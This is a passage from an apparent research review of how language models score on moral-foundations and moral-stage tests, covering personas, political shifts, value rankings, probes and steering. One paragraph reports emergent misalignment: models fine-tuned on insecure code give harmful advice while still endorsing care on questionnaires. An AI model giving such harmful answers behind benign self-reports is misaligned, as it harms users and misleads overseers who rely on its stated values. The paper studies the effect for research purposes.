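| Model | Robustness | Spread within a role | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.7 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.7 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.5 | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12.9 | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.10 | 1.04 |
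| Llama 4 Scout | 4.6 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 | 0.31 | 0.70 |

Robustness varied about 33-fold across the 15 models, and model family accounted for 96 percent of the variation on a logarithmic scale. The 33-fold range exaggerates the difference because robustness is calculated by dividing by a very small number. Even DeepSeek V3's answers typically varied by only about a third of a point within a role, though all the models would have varied more at a temperature above the 0.1 used here.

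Susceptibility varied only 1.6-fold and barely correlated with robustness (−0.03). The two Claude models were by far the most robust, but they changed their answers between roles about as much as the average model. Costa and colleagues conjecture that Anthropic's training, in which a model repeatedly criticises its own answers against a set of principles, gave Claude a clearer picture of how different people reason. But a model that repeated the same stereotype every time would also be robust, and neither measure compares a persona's answers with those of real people.

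Costa and colleagues infer that post-training mainly determines robustness, because robustness depends so heavily on model family, and that learning to predict text mainly determines susceptibility. The first inference is plausible, although models in one family usually share training text as well as post-training. The second is weaker, because a sample of 15 models in six families is too small to rule out a real effect of family on susceptibility. Family accounted for 54 percent of the variation, compared with about 36 percent expected by chance. Later work by two of the same researchers also counts against the second inference. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) trained four finished models further on code with security flaws, and susceptibility rose by 37 to 112 percent.

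Personas moved the binding foundations more than the individualizing ones. Average susceptibility across the 15 models was 0.55 for fairness and 0.63 for care, but 0.86 for authority, 0.89 for loyalty and 0.98 for purity. One reason may be that models already rate care and fairness so high that few personas can raise them further.

Costa and colleagues single out three personas that produced especially large shifts: a traditionalist who believes people should celebrate Christmas only in December, a hardcore fan of the Turkish football club Galatasaray, and a statistician wary of misreading a certain kind of data analysis. The scores are averages across models.

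| Persona | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 4.41 | 2.53 | 2.55 | 1.95 | 1.92 |
| Christmas traditionalist | 4.20 | 3.61 | 3.96 | 4.58 | 4.40 | −0.41 |
| Galatasaray fan | 4.12 | 4.66 | 4.74 | 3.18 | 3.03 | 0.74 |
| Sceptical statistician | 2.91 | 3.51 | 1.63 | 1.64 | 1.02 | 1.78 |

The models rate everything lower with the statistician persona, but the gap is almost the same as with no persona. The Christmas traditionalist persona reverses the gap. Its description doesn't mention obedience, chastity or disgust, so the models inferred a moral outlook from the word "traditionalist" and one opinion about a holiday. The direction may be right, but an authority score of 4.58 out of 5 is extreme for so little information.

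### From moral values to politics

In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether assigning a model a foundation profile changes its politics, the reverse of testing whether a political label changes its foundation profile. They told each of 12 models, including GPT-5.2, that it had agreed with all the MFQ items for one foundation, or that it had disagreed with all of them. The model then responded to the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, an online quiz that scores people from −10 to 10 on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian).

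The table shows the average difference between endorsing a foundation and rejecting it. Negative numbers mean a move to the economic left or towards social libertarianism. In the last two columns, the model predicted the political answers of another person with that moral profile.

| Foundation | Own answers, economic | Own answers, social | Predicted person, economic | Predicted person, social |
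|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −5.8 | −3.7 | −5.9 | −4.9 |
| Fairness | −6.5 | −3.9 | −6.4 | −4.8 |
| Loyalty | +1.8 | +5.4 | +1.8 | +6.6 |
| Authority | +2.9 | +6.8 | +2.8 | +7.5 |
| Purity | +0.6 | +4.8 | 0.0 | +5.3 |

The models shifted in the same directions as people do. Care and fairness profiles moved them left and towards libertarianism, while profiles based on the binding foundations moved them towards authoritarianism and had much less effect on their economic positions. Yuan and colleagues also had each model play a political strategist choosing the positions most likely to win over a voter with the given profile. In that role, the social shift for authority grew to 9.3 points.

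There are two reasons to be cautious about the size of these shifts. First, the comparison is between opposite extremes. Someone who disagrees with every care item denies even that cruelty matters to right and wrong, which hardly anyone believes. Second, the two tests overlap. The Political Compass has a proposition about teaching children discipline, and the MFQ has one about teaching them respect for authority, so a model that has endorsed one is likely to stay consistent and endorse the other.

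Yuan and colleagues compared the models with 100 people, but only on utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences, and deontology, which judges them by duties and rules. People who mostly endorsed utilitarian choices were 0.8 points further right economically and 1.9 points more authoritarian than people who mostly rejected them. The models moved in the same directions, by 2.4 and 2.0 points. The study did not make this comparison for the five moral foundations, so it cannot show whether models exaggerate the link between those foundations and politics.

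### Personas and stage scores

There is much less evidence on how personas affect stage scores. Kasat and colleagues found that playing a moral philosopher did not significantly change models' average stage, but most answers were already at Stage 5 or 6, so there was little room for the role to raise them. Testing a role that might lower the score would be more informative, and DIT scores have more room to move in either direction.

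A direct counterpart to Emler's experiment would give the DIT to the same models with no persona and as a liberal, a moderate and a conservative. It could use Tanmay and colleagues' method for shuffling the considerations. The models would also take the MFQ in each role, in a separate conversation, to confirm that the persona had changed their foundation profiles.

A conservative persona could lower the P-score without loss of understanding. Suppose that, for one story, a model without a persona ranks considerations from Stages 5, 4, 6 and 3, in that order, which gives a P-score of 60. If the conservative persona only swaps the top two, the P-score falls to 50 and the maintaining-norms score rises from 30 to 40. The same swap in every story would lower the overall P-score by 10 points, about the difference between the liberal and conservative congregations that Narvaez and her colleagues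 studied.

Where the points go would therefore matter as much as how many the model loses:

- If they go to maintaining norms, the persona prefers law and established practice, as the human data would lead one to expect. A drop much larger than 10 points would suggest exaggeration.
- If they go to personal interests, the model may be portraying conservatives as selfish, which would fit DaVinci2's refusals to donate.
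- If they go to meaningless considerations, or the P-score falls to chance under every persona, the longer prompt has probably confused the model.
- If the P-score stays the same while the foundation profile changes, the DIT is measuring something other than political content, at least in that model.
- If a liberal persona scores higher than no persona, the model could recognise more post-conventional considerations than it chose by default. Its ordinary P-score would then partly reflect preference, as Emler argued about his students.

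A drop in the P-score under the conservative persona would still be ambiguous. The test might offer too few principled considerations that a conservative would choose, or the model might portray conservatives as weaker reasoners. To tell which, researchers could ask the model, still in the conservative role, to write the most principled argument it can for its choice. Trained coders who did not know the persona would then assign each argument a stage. If the arguments reached Stage 5 while the P-score stayed low, the test's list of considerations would be the more likely cause.

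It would also help to vary the personas' education along with their politics, by including liberals and conservatives who left school at 18 and others with graduate degrees. If the degree moved the P-score much more than the politics did, the score would mainly reflect the model's idea of how educated people reason. If the politics mattered more, the evidence for Emler's claim would look stronger for models than it does for people.

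### Changed values or a portrayal?

Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos (2025), in *The Ethics Engine*, describe a software tool that gives models psychological tests while they play different roles. They regard the differences between roles as evidence of what a model has learned, accurately or not, about how various groups think. On this view, a model that scores high on authority while playing a conservative is predicting what a conservative would say, and if the score is exaggerated, the model is wrong about conservatives.

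Yuan and colleagues' results support this interpretation. Their models' answers shifted about as much when predicting someone else's answers as when giving their own, and sometimes more. A model can predict a person's answers without adopting that person's values, so it can also shift its own answers without adopting them. For five of the seven values tested, the models' brief explanations also stuck more closely to the assigned value in the prediction task. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model answering for itself brings in some of its own leanings, which would make its answers in a role a mixture of those leanings and the assigned value.

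Even if a persona score is a prediction, a model that changes more between roles is not necessarily better at portraying people, as Costa and Vicente's experiment shows. Training on insecure code made their models give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment, and also made their personas cruder. The share of GPT-4o's ratings that were either 0 or 5 rose from 19 percent to 73 percent, compared with 48 percent after similar training on secure code. Extreme ratings push the personas' averages apart, so susceptibility rose even though the portrayals had become less nuanced and less steady. The models lost no detectable accuracy on a test of general knowledge, so a broad decline in ability is an unlikely explanation.

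The same experiment suggests that retraining a model and giving it a role can change its MFQ scores in different ways. When the original models played toxic characters, their care and fairness scores fell. Most of the models trained on insecure code rated all five foundations high when they answered without a persona. They gave harmful advice but still endorsed care, so MFQ scores can fail to reflect a serious change in a model's behavior.

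There may also be no real model behind the roles. Costa and Vicente discuss the persona selection model, a theory from researchers at Anthropic. It holds that a language model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the assistant. If this theory is right, the unprompted profile also portrays a character. It would still differ from a Christmas traditionalist's profile, because developers trained the model to be the assistant and that is the character most users meet.

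Researchers could test whether a persona's effects last by telling the model that the role is over and giving it the MFQ again in the same conversation. If the pre-persona profile returns, the persona was only a temporary portrayal. If some of the shift remains, the role has affected answers that the model gives as itself. But even a temporary portrayal can matter in practice, as DaVinci2's refusals to donate show.

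## Whether the scores match a model's judgements and internal representations

A model that rates loyalty as barely relevant on the MFQ should judge disloyal acts leniently. If it doesn't, its loyalty score reflects how it fills in questionnaires and reveals little about its moral judgements. A one-line prompt that gives a model a political persona can change both its ratings and how much it gives to charity. This is already some reason to doubt the scores, since both can change without one explaining the other.

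### Are models hypocrites?

*Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) compared abstract values with concrete judgements in GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. In each conversation, the model answered the 30-item MFQ and rated 68 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes. Half of the 200 conversations with each model began with the MFQ and half with the vignettes. The researchers discarded conversations with incomplete or careless answers, which left 189 from GPT-4 and 158 from Claude.

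They define hypocrisy as a conflict between the values someone endorses in the abstract and their judgement of particular acts. A person would be a hypocrite in this sense if they called fairness highly relevant but saw nothing wrong with a runner taking a shortcut in a marathon.

They first checked whether the answers were consistent within each instrument, using Cronbach's alpha. If a foundation has k items whose answers vary about equally and correlate at r on average, then

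α = k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r].

Six items with an average correlation of 0.32 have an alpha of 0.74, the human average on the MFQ. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.7. Nunes and colleagues then tried to predict the ratings of each group of vignettes from the five MFQ scores.

| | Alpha, MFQ | Alpha, vignettes | Variation in vignette ratings that MFQ scores explain |
|---|---|---|---|
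| People | 0.74 | 0.87 | 17 to 38 percent |
| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1 to 6 percent |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 4 to 10 percent |

People's MFQ score for each foundation helped to predict how they rated that foundation's vignettes. For GPT-4, this was true only of loyalty. Claude's purity score predicted its ratings of all seven groups of vignettes, and it predicted the loyalty ratings more strongly than the purity ratings. Nunes and colleagues concluded that both models were hypocrites.

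The numbers do not support that conclusion, because the human and model samples vary for different reasons. People differ in their values, so those who care more about loyalty should also condemn disloyalty more. The 189 GPT-4 conversations all come from one model. If it held exactly the same values in every conversation, its answers would differ only at random, and its MFQ scores would explain none of the variation in its responses to the vignettes.

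Suppose a model's loyalty scores in four conversations are 1.4, 1.6, 1.4 and 1.6, and its ratings of disloyal acts are 1.5, 1.5, 1.7 and 1.7. The correlation is zero, even though the model shows little concern for loyalty on both instruments in every conversation. Nunes and colleagues treated each conversation as a separate participant because users encounter a model in separate conversations. This is a sensible way to study variation between conversations, but it cannot show whether a model's usual values match its usual judgements.

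The high alphas show that some of the variation was systematic. In some conversations, a model rated most items for a foundation higher than usual. It gave its ratings as a list, so a high rating early in the list may have raised later ones. These shifts mostly did not carry over from one instrument to the other.

Comparing averages would be a better test. A model that scores lower than people on MFQ loyalty should also judge the loyalty vignettes more leniently than people do. Later results suggest this pattern, although they come from separate studies. Shao and colleagues found lower MFQ scores for loyalty than for care and fairness, and Kirgis found that models were most lenient, relative to people, about disloyalty.

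### Choosing the worse of two acts

The research review *Language Model Moral Competence* links the hypocrisy result to the MoralBench benchmark, where models that do well at agreeing or disagreeing with moral statements often struggle to choose between two of them. A newer experiment tests such choices directly and appears to be the closest thing to an update of Nunes and colleagues' study.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, pairs of vignettes and asked which act was worse. They divided care into physical and emotional harm and added liberty, which made seven principles and 21 pairs. They used six sets of vignettes, from the most severe to the least, and presented every pair in both orders, so each model completed 12 sets of 21 choices.

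They wanted to know whether each set of choices fitted a single ranking. If a model considers wounding someone worse than betraying a team, and betraying a team worse than insulting a teacher, it should also consider wounding someone worse than insulting a teacher. If it picks the insult as worse than the wounding, no ranking of the three acts can describe its choices.

The models' choices fitted a ranking in 36 of the 60 sets when the model had to favour the higher-ranked violation in each pair at least half the time. When it had to do so at least 90 percent of the time, only 8 sets fitted, 6 of them from GPT-5.2. Wasson and colleagues consider this structure weak and unstable, but it is far from random. Seven principles can be ranked in 5,040 ways, and their 21 pairs can be settled in 2,097,152 ways, so a model that chose at random for each pair would produce a ranking only 0.24 percent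 of the time.

However, the rankings depended heavily on which act came first. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, Grok judged physical harm the worst of the seven violations in one order and the second least bad in the other. A model that chose by position could even produce an orderly ranking if the prompts always listed the principles in the same sequence.

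When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, four of the five models had a clear ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, this ranking did not match any individual set, and the researchers call it an artifact of averaging. This may be too harsh, because averaging over both orders of the options is the usual way to cancel a preference for the first one. But they also averaged over different vignettes, so the result does not show which kind of averaging produced the ranking. Averaging only the two orders within each severity level would separate the two effects.

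The common ranking may not reflect the models' values either. People rated the physical harm vignettes as more severe than the loyalty ones at every level, so the models could have been responding to the severity of the acts.

The scores in a foundation profile are averages too. They can describe a model's general tendency correctly and still predict poorly what the model will choose when two values conflict.

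### Do the foundations form groups?

A loyalty score makes sense only if answers to the loyalty items tend to rise and fall together. Moral Foundations Theory also predicts that people who value one binding foundation will value the others. Andersen and Dichas used Norwegian norms that Enstad and Finseraas collected from 1,282 people, and these norms fit the prediction well. The means below are sums of six ratings from 1 to 6, and the last four columns are correlations between foundations.

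| Foundation | Mean | Alpha | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 26.7 | 0.62 | | | | |
| Fairness | 27.0 | 0.64 | 0.61 | | | |
| Loyalty | 21.6 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.30 | | |
| Authority | 22.0 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.67 | |
| Purity | 20.0 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

Care and fairness correlate at 0.61 and the binding foundations at 0.64 to 0.67, while correlations between the two groups are much lower.

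Researchers use confirmatory factor analysis to test whether the MFQ's items divide into five foundations, which correlations between total scores do not show. This method checks how well a proposed set of underlying factors accounts for the correlations between items. The five-factor model often fits MFQ responses poorly.

De Buck and Pauwels (2023), in *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, gave a 20-item Dutch version of the questionnaire to 1,496 Belgian students. The analysis could not fit five factors because the fairness and purity factors were too highly correlated. The best alternative had three factors, with care and fairness combined, loyalty and authority combined, and purity alone. Its comparative fit index was only 0.72, when 0.95 is the usual standard for a good fit. A model with only individualizing and binding factors scored 0.65.

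Alphas in the Belgian study ranged from 0.41 to 0.53, partly because the short version has only four items per foundation. Six items of the same quality should give alphas between about 0.51 and 0.63, which is still low. De Buck and Pauwels advise against using the short version. Of the earlier studies they review, one failed to reproduce the five factors across 27 countries, while another found them stable across Western and non-Western cultures.

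A model that fails to show five neat factors may therefore be no different from many human samples.

Kirgis looked for the groups in models by correlating average vignette ratings across the 21 models. This is closer to the human analysis than correlating ratings from repeated conversations with one model, because different models can have different values. The strongest correlations were among loyalty, authority and purity, as the theory predicts. Care did not correlate strongly with fairness, but it did correlate with authority and purity.

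Kirgis suggests that all developers try to prevent toxic output, whatever other values their models have. Many of the vignettes about purity and disrespect describe crude behaviour, so a model that learned to avoid anything offensive might judge both crude behaviour and cruelty harshly. A general tendency towards harsh ratings would explain the pattern less well, because it should also make the ratings for care and fairness rise together.

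The lack of a significant correlation between care and fairness could still be due to the small sample. With 21 independent models, a correlation has to reach about 0.43 to be statistically significant, and these models come from only six companies, so they may not be independent. A correlation would also be harder to detect if nearly all of them rate fairness violations about equally.

### Looking inside with a linear probe

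When a model reads a sentence, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a concept from those numbers. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cut-off. For example, a probe for care should give high totals for sentences about cruelty and low totals for neutral ones.

A probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. If the probes for care and fairness use similar weights, their directions have a cosine similarity near 1. A value near 0 means the directions are unrelated.

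In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained such probes on three open models from the Allen Institute for AI that had not been post-trained. Each of six foundations, including liberty, had 40 moral sentences, each paired with a neutral sentence of similar length and topic. The probes identified the moral sentences almost perfectly. The table shows how similar the probes' directions were in one middle layer of the smallest model.

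| | Care | Fairness | Liberty | Loyalty | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.26 | | | | |
| Liberty | 0.22 | 0.24 | | | |
| Loyalty | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.32 | | |
| Authority | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.33 | |
| Purity | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

The average is 0.26, so the model separates the foundations but also represents something they share. Probes for six non-moral properties, such as tense and topic, averaged only 0.013. The study did not compare the foundations with sentences that were emotional but not moral, so the shared element might still be emotional charge.

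Reblitz-Richardson found no evidence that the foundations form individualizing and binding groups. In the table, with liberty counted as individualizing, pairs from the same group average 0.265 and pairs from different groups average 0.260. The formal test is weak because there are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three, so the p-value would have been 0.10 even if the predicted division had fitted best. But the predicted division never ranked higher than fourth in this model.

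Yu and colleagues used a related method on their seven pairs of open models, but did not train a classifier. They found a direction for each foundation by averaging a model's activations for about 200 vignettes on that foundation and subtracting its average for a comparison set. They then tested whether these directions also picked out Reddit posts that people had labelled with the same foundation.

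The scores separated relevant posts from comparison posts only modestly. In the typical model before post-training, a post relevant to authority, the most distinct foundation, scored higher than a comparison post about 61 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. For loyalty the figure was 56 percent. Both figures come from whichever layer separated the posts best. Reblitz-Richardson's nearly perfect results come from a much easier task, separating matched pairs of short sentences written by another language model.

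Yu and colleagues did not find the two expected groups either. Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models. But purity was far from the other foundations in 12 models, and fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12. They describe a middle group of fairness, loyalty and authority, with care and purity outside it.

The two studies seem to disagree about purity. Reblitz-Richardson reports that the most stable pattern was care and purity falling into the same cluster, which happened in 10 of 16 layers. Yet the table above looks much like Yu and colleagues' description. With liberty left out, the three most similar foundations are fairness, loyalty and authority, while care and purity have the lowest average similarity to the rest. A clustering program may sometimes put care and purity together because neither fits well with the others. However, the differences are only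 a few hundredths and come from one layer of one model.

A foundation's direction also evidently depends a great deal on the sentences used to compute it. Reblitz-Richardson recomputed the directions in a larger model from 30 of the published vignettes and compared them with those from the original sentences. The two directions for the same foundation had a similarity of only 0.07 to 0.21, whereas different foundations within the original data had a similarity of about 0.41 by the same method. Random error must account for some of this, since there were only five vignettes per foundation.

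Even with better data, failing to find the theory's groups among these directions would be weak evidence at most against Moral Foundations Theory. The theory groups loyalty with purity because people who value one tend to value the other. It does not require the two ideas to be similar in meaning, which is closer to what these directions measure. A model could represent betrayal and sexual impurity quite differently and still condemn both. Kirgis's correlations between models test the theory's grouping more directly, and they support the binding group but not the individualizing one.

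### Moving the scores from inside

A direction might allow a researcher to recognise a foundation without having any effect on the model's answers. To test this, Yu and colleagues added the direction to the model's activations while it answered the MFQ-2:

new activations = old activations + α × direction.

A positive α should raise the foundation's score and a negative one should lower it. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score changed almost in proportion to α. Steering along binding directions also made the models describe themselves as more conservative.

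The directions came from vignettes about particular acts, yet they changed answers to general statements. These models therefore have some internal connection between the two, a link that Nunes and colleagues did not find in GPT-4 and Claude. Steering along a direction shows only that it can change an answer, so the models may not normally rely on this connection.

Andersen and Dichas had much less success with a simpler version of the method. They took one sentence expressing loyalty and one expressing betrayal, subtracted the betrayal sentence's activations from the loyalty sentence's, and added five times the difference at layer 15. In two Qwen models, the five foundation scores became almost identical. The results for Google's Gemma 4 were less extreme.

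| Gemma 4 | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Distance from Norwegians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.7 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.7 | 5.42 |
| Towards loyalty | 27.0 | 26.9 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 30.6 | 5.67 |
| Towards betrayal | 29.9 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 | 1.87 |

Steering towards loyalty raised the loyalty score by 5.7 points, but it also raised authority by more than 8 and purity by 5.9. Some spillover is reasonable, because people who value loyalty tend to value authority and purity too. The drop of nearly 8 points in care and fairness is harder to explain that way. Steering towards betrayal should have lowered loyalty but raised it by 1 point. In both cases, the main effect was to bring the five scores closer together.

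The last column is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how people's scores vary together. For just two foundations, with a model z₁ and z₂ standard deviations from the human averages and a human correlation of r, it is

d² = (z₁² + z₂² − 2r × z₁ × z₂) ÷ (1 − r²).

Care and fairness correlate at 0.61 in the Norwegian data, so a model one standard deviation above average on both has a d² of 1.2. If the model is instead one standard deviation below average on fairness, its d² rises to 5.1, because few people have that combination.

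By this measure, pushing Gemma towards betrayal brought its profile much closer to that of Norwegians. Its care and fairness scores had been far above the human average, and the push happened to lower them by flattening the profile. A small distance between a model's scores and people's scores is therefore weak evidence that the model shares their values.

Prompts moved the scores more reliably. Andersen and Dichas wrote one persona who cared above all about protecting individuals and another devoted to loyalty, tradition and community. In the three models that passed their attention check, the care and fairness scores were higher with the first persona and the binding scores were higher with the second. The two differences totalled between 20 and 33 points out of a possible 60.

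A third persona described an ordinary Norwegian survey respondent without mentioning any scores. Averaged across two versions of the rating scale, it cut Gemma's distance from the human average by 44 percent and Qwen3-14B's by 62 percent. But it also called the respondent's moral outlook "moderate", and that word alone could have made extreme ratings milder.

The same persona helped a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, pass the attention check. When the researchers reversed the numbering of the scale, the model's chance of passing fell to about 30 percent, but with the persona it rose to about 98 percent. Without the persona, the model apparently responded more to the position of the numbers than to their meaning, so its ordinary MFQ score may not have measured any values at all.

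Differences in method probably explain why Yu and colleagues could steer individual scores while Andersen and Dichas could not. Yu and colleagues averaged over hundreds of vignettes and searched for the best layer in each model. A direction from a single pair of sentences also captures any other differences between the sentences, such as tone. But Yu and colleagues' main results track the score of the foundation they steered, and the Gemma results show why the other four scores matter. A direction that raises all the binding scores equally would pass a test that measured only loyalty.

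### Comparable evidence for stages

None of these experiments tested whether models represent Kohlberg's stages internally. The closest evidence comes from models' answers, such as the apparent mismatches between justifications and choices that Kasat and colleagues reported. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, interprets the drop in DIT scores across languages and prompts as a sign that models match the form of a good answer without reasoning from principles. A poor grasp of some languages could explain part of the drop.

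The same internal methods could separate sophistication from content more directly than the existing scores do. Researchers could write loyalty arguments at Stage 2 and Stage 5, train a probe to tell them apart, and then test it on arguments about individual rights. If the probe still worked, the model would represent something about an argument's stage that does not depend on the value the argument appeals to. If it worked only on loyalty arguments, it would have learned particular phrases. The arguments would have to be equally long and complex, or the probe might detect elaborate prose instead of stage.

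Steering could then show whether that direction affects the model's scores. Adding it while the model takes the DIT should raise the P-score, but adding it during the MFQ should leave the foundation profile roughly unchanged. If the care and fairness scores rose along with the P-score, the two tests would overlap in the model's internal representations as well as in their content.
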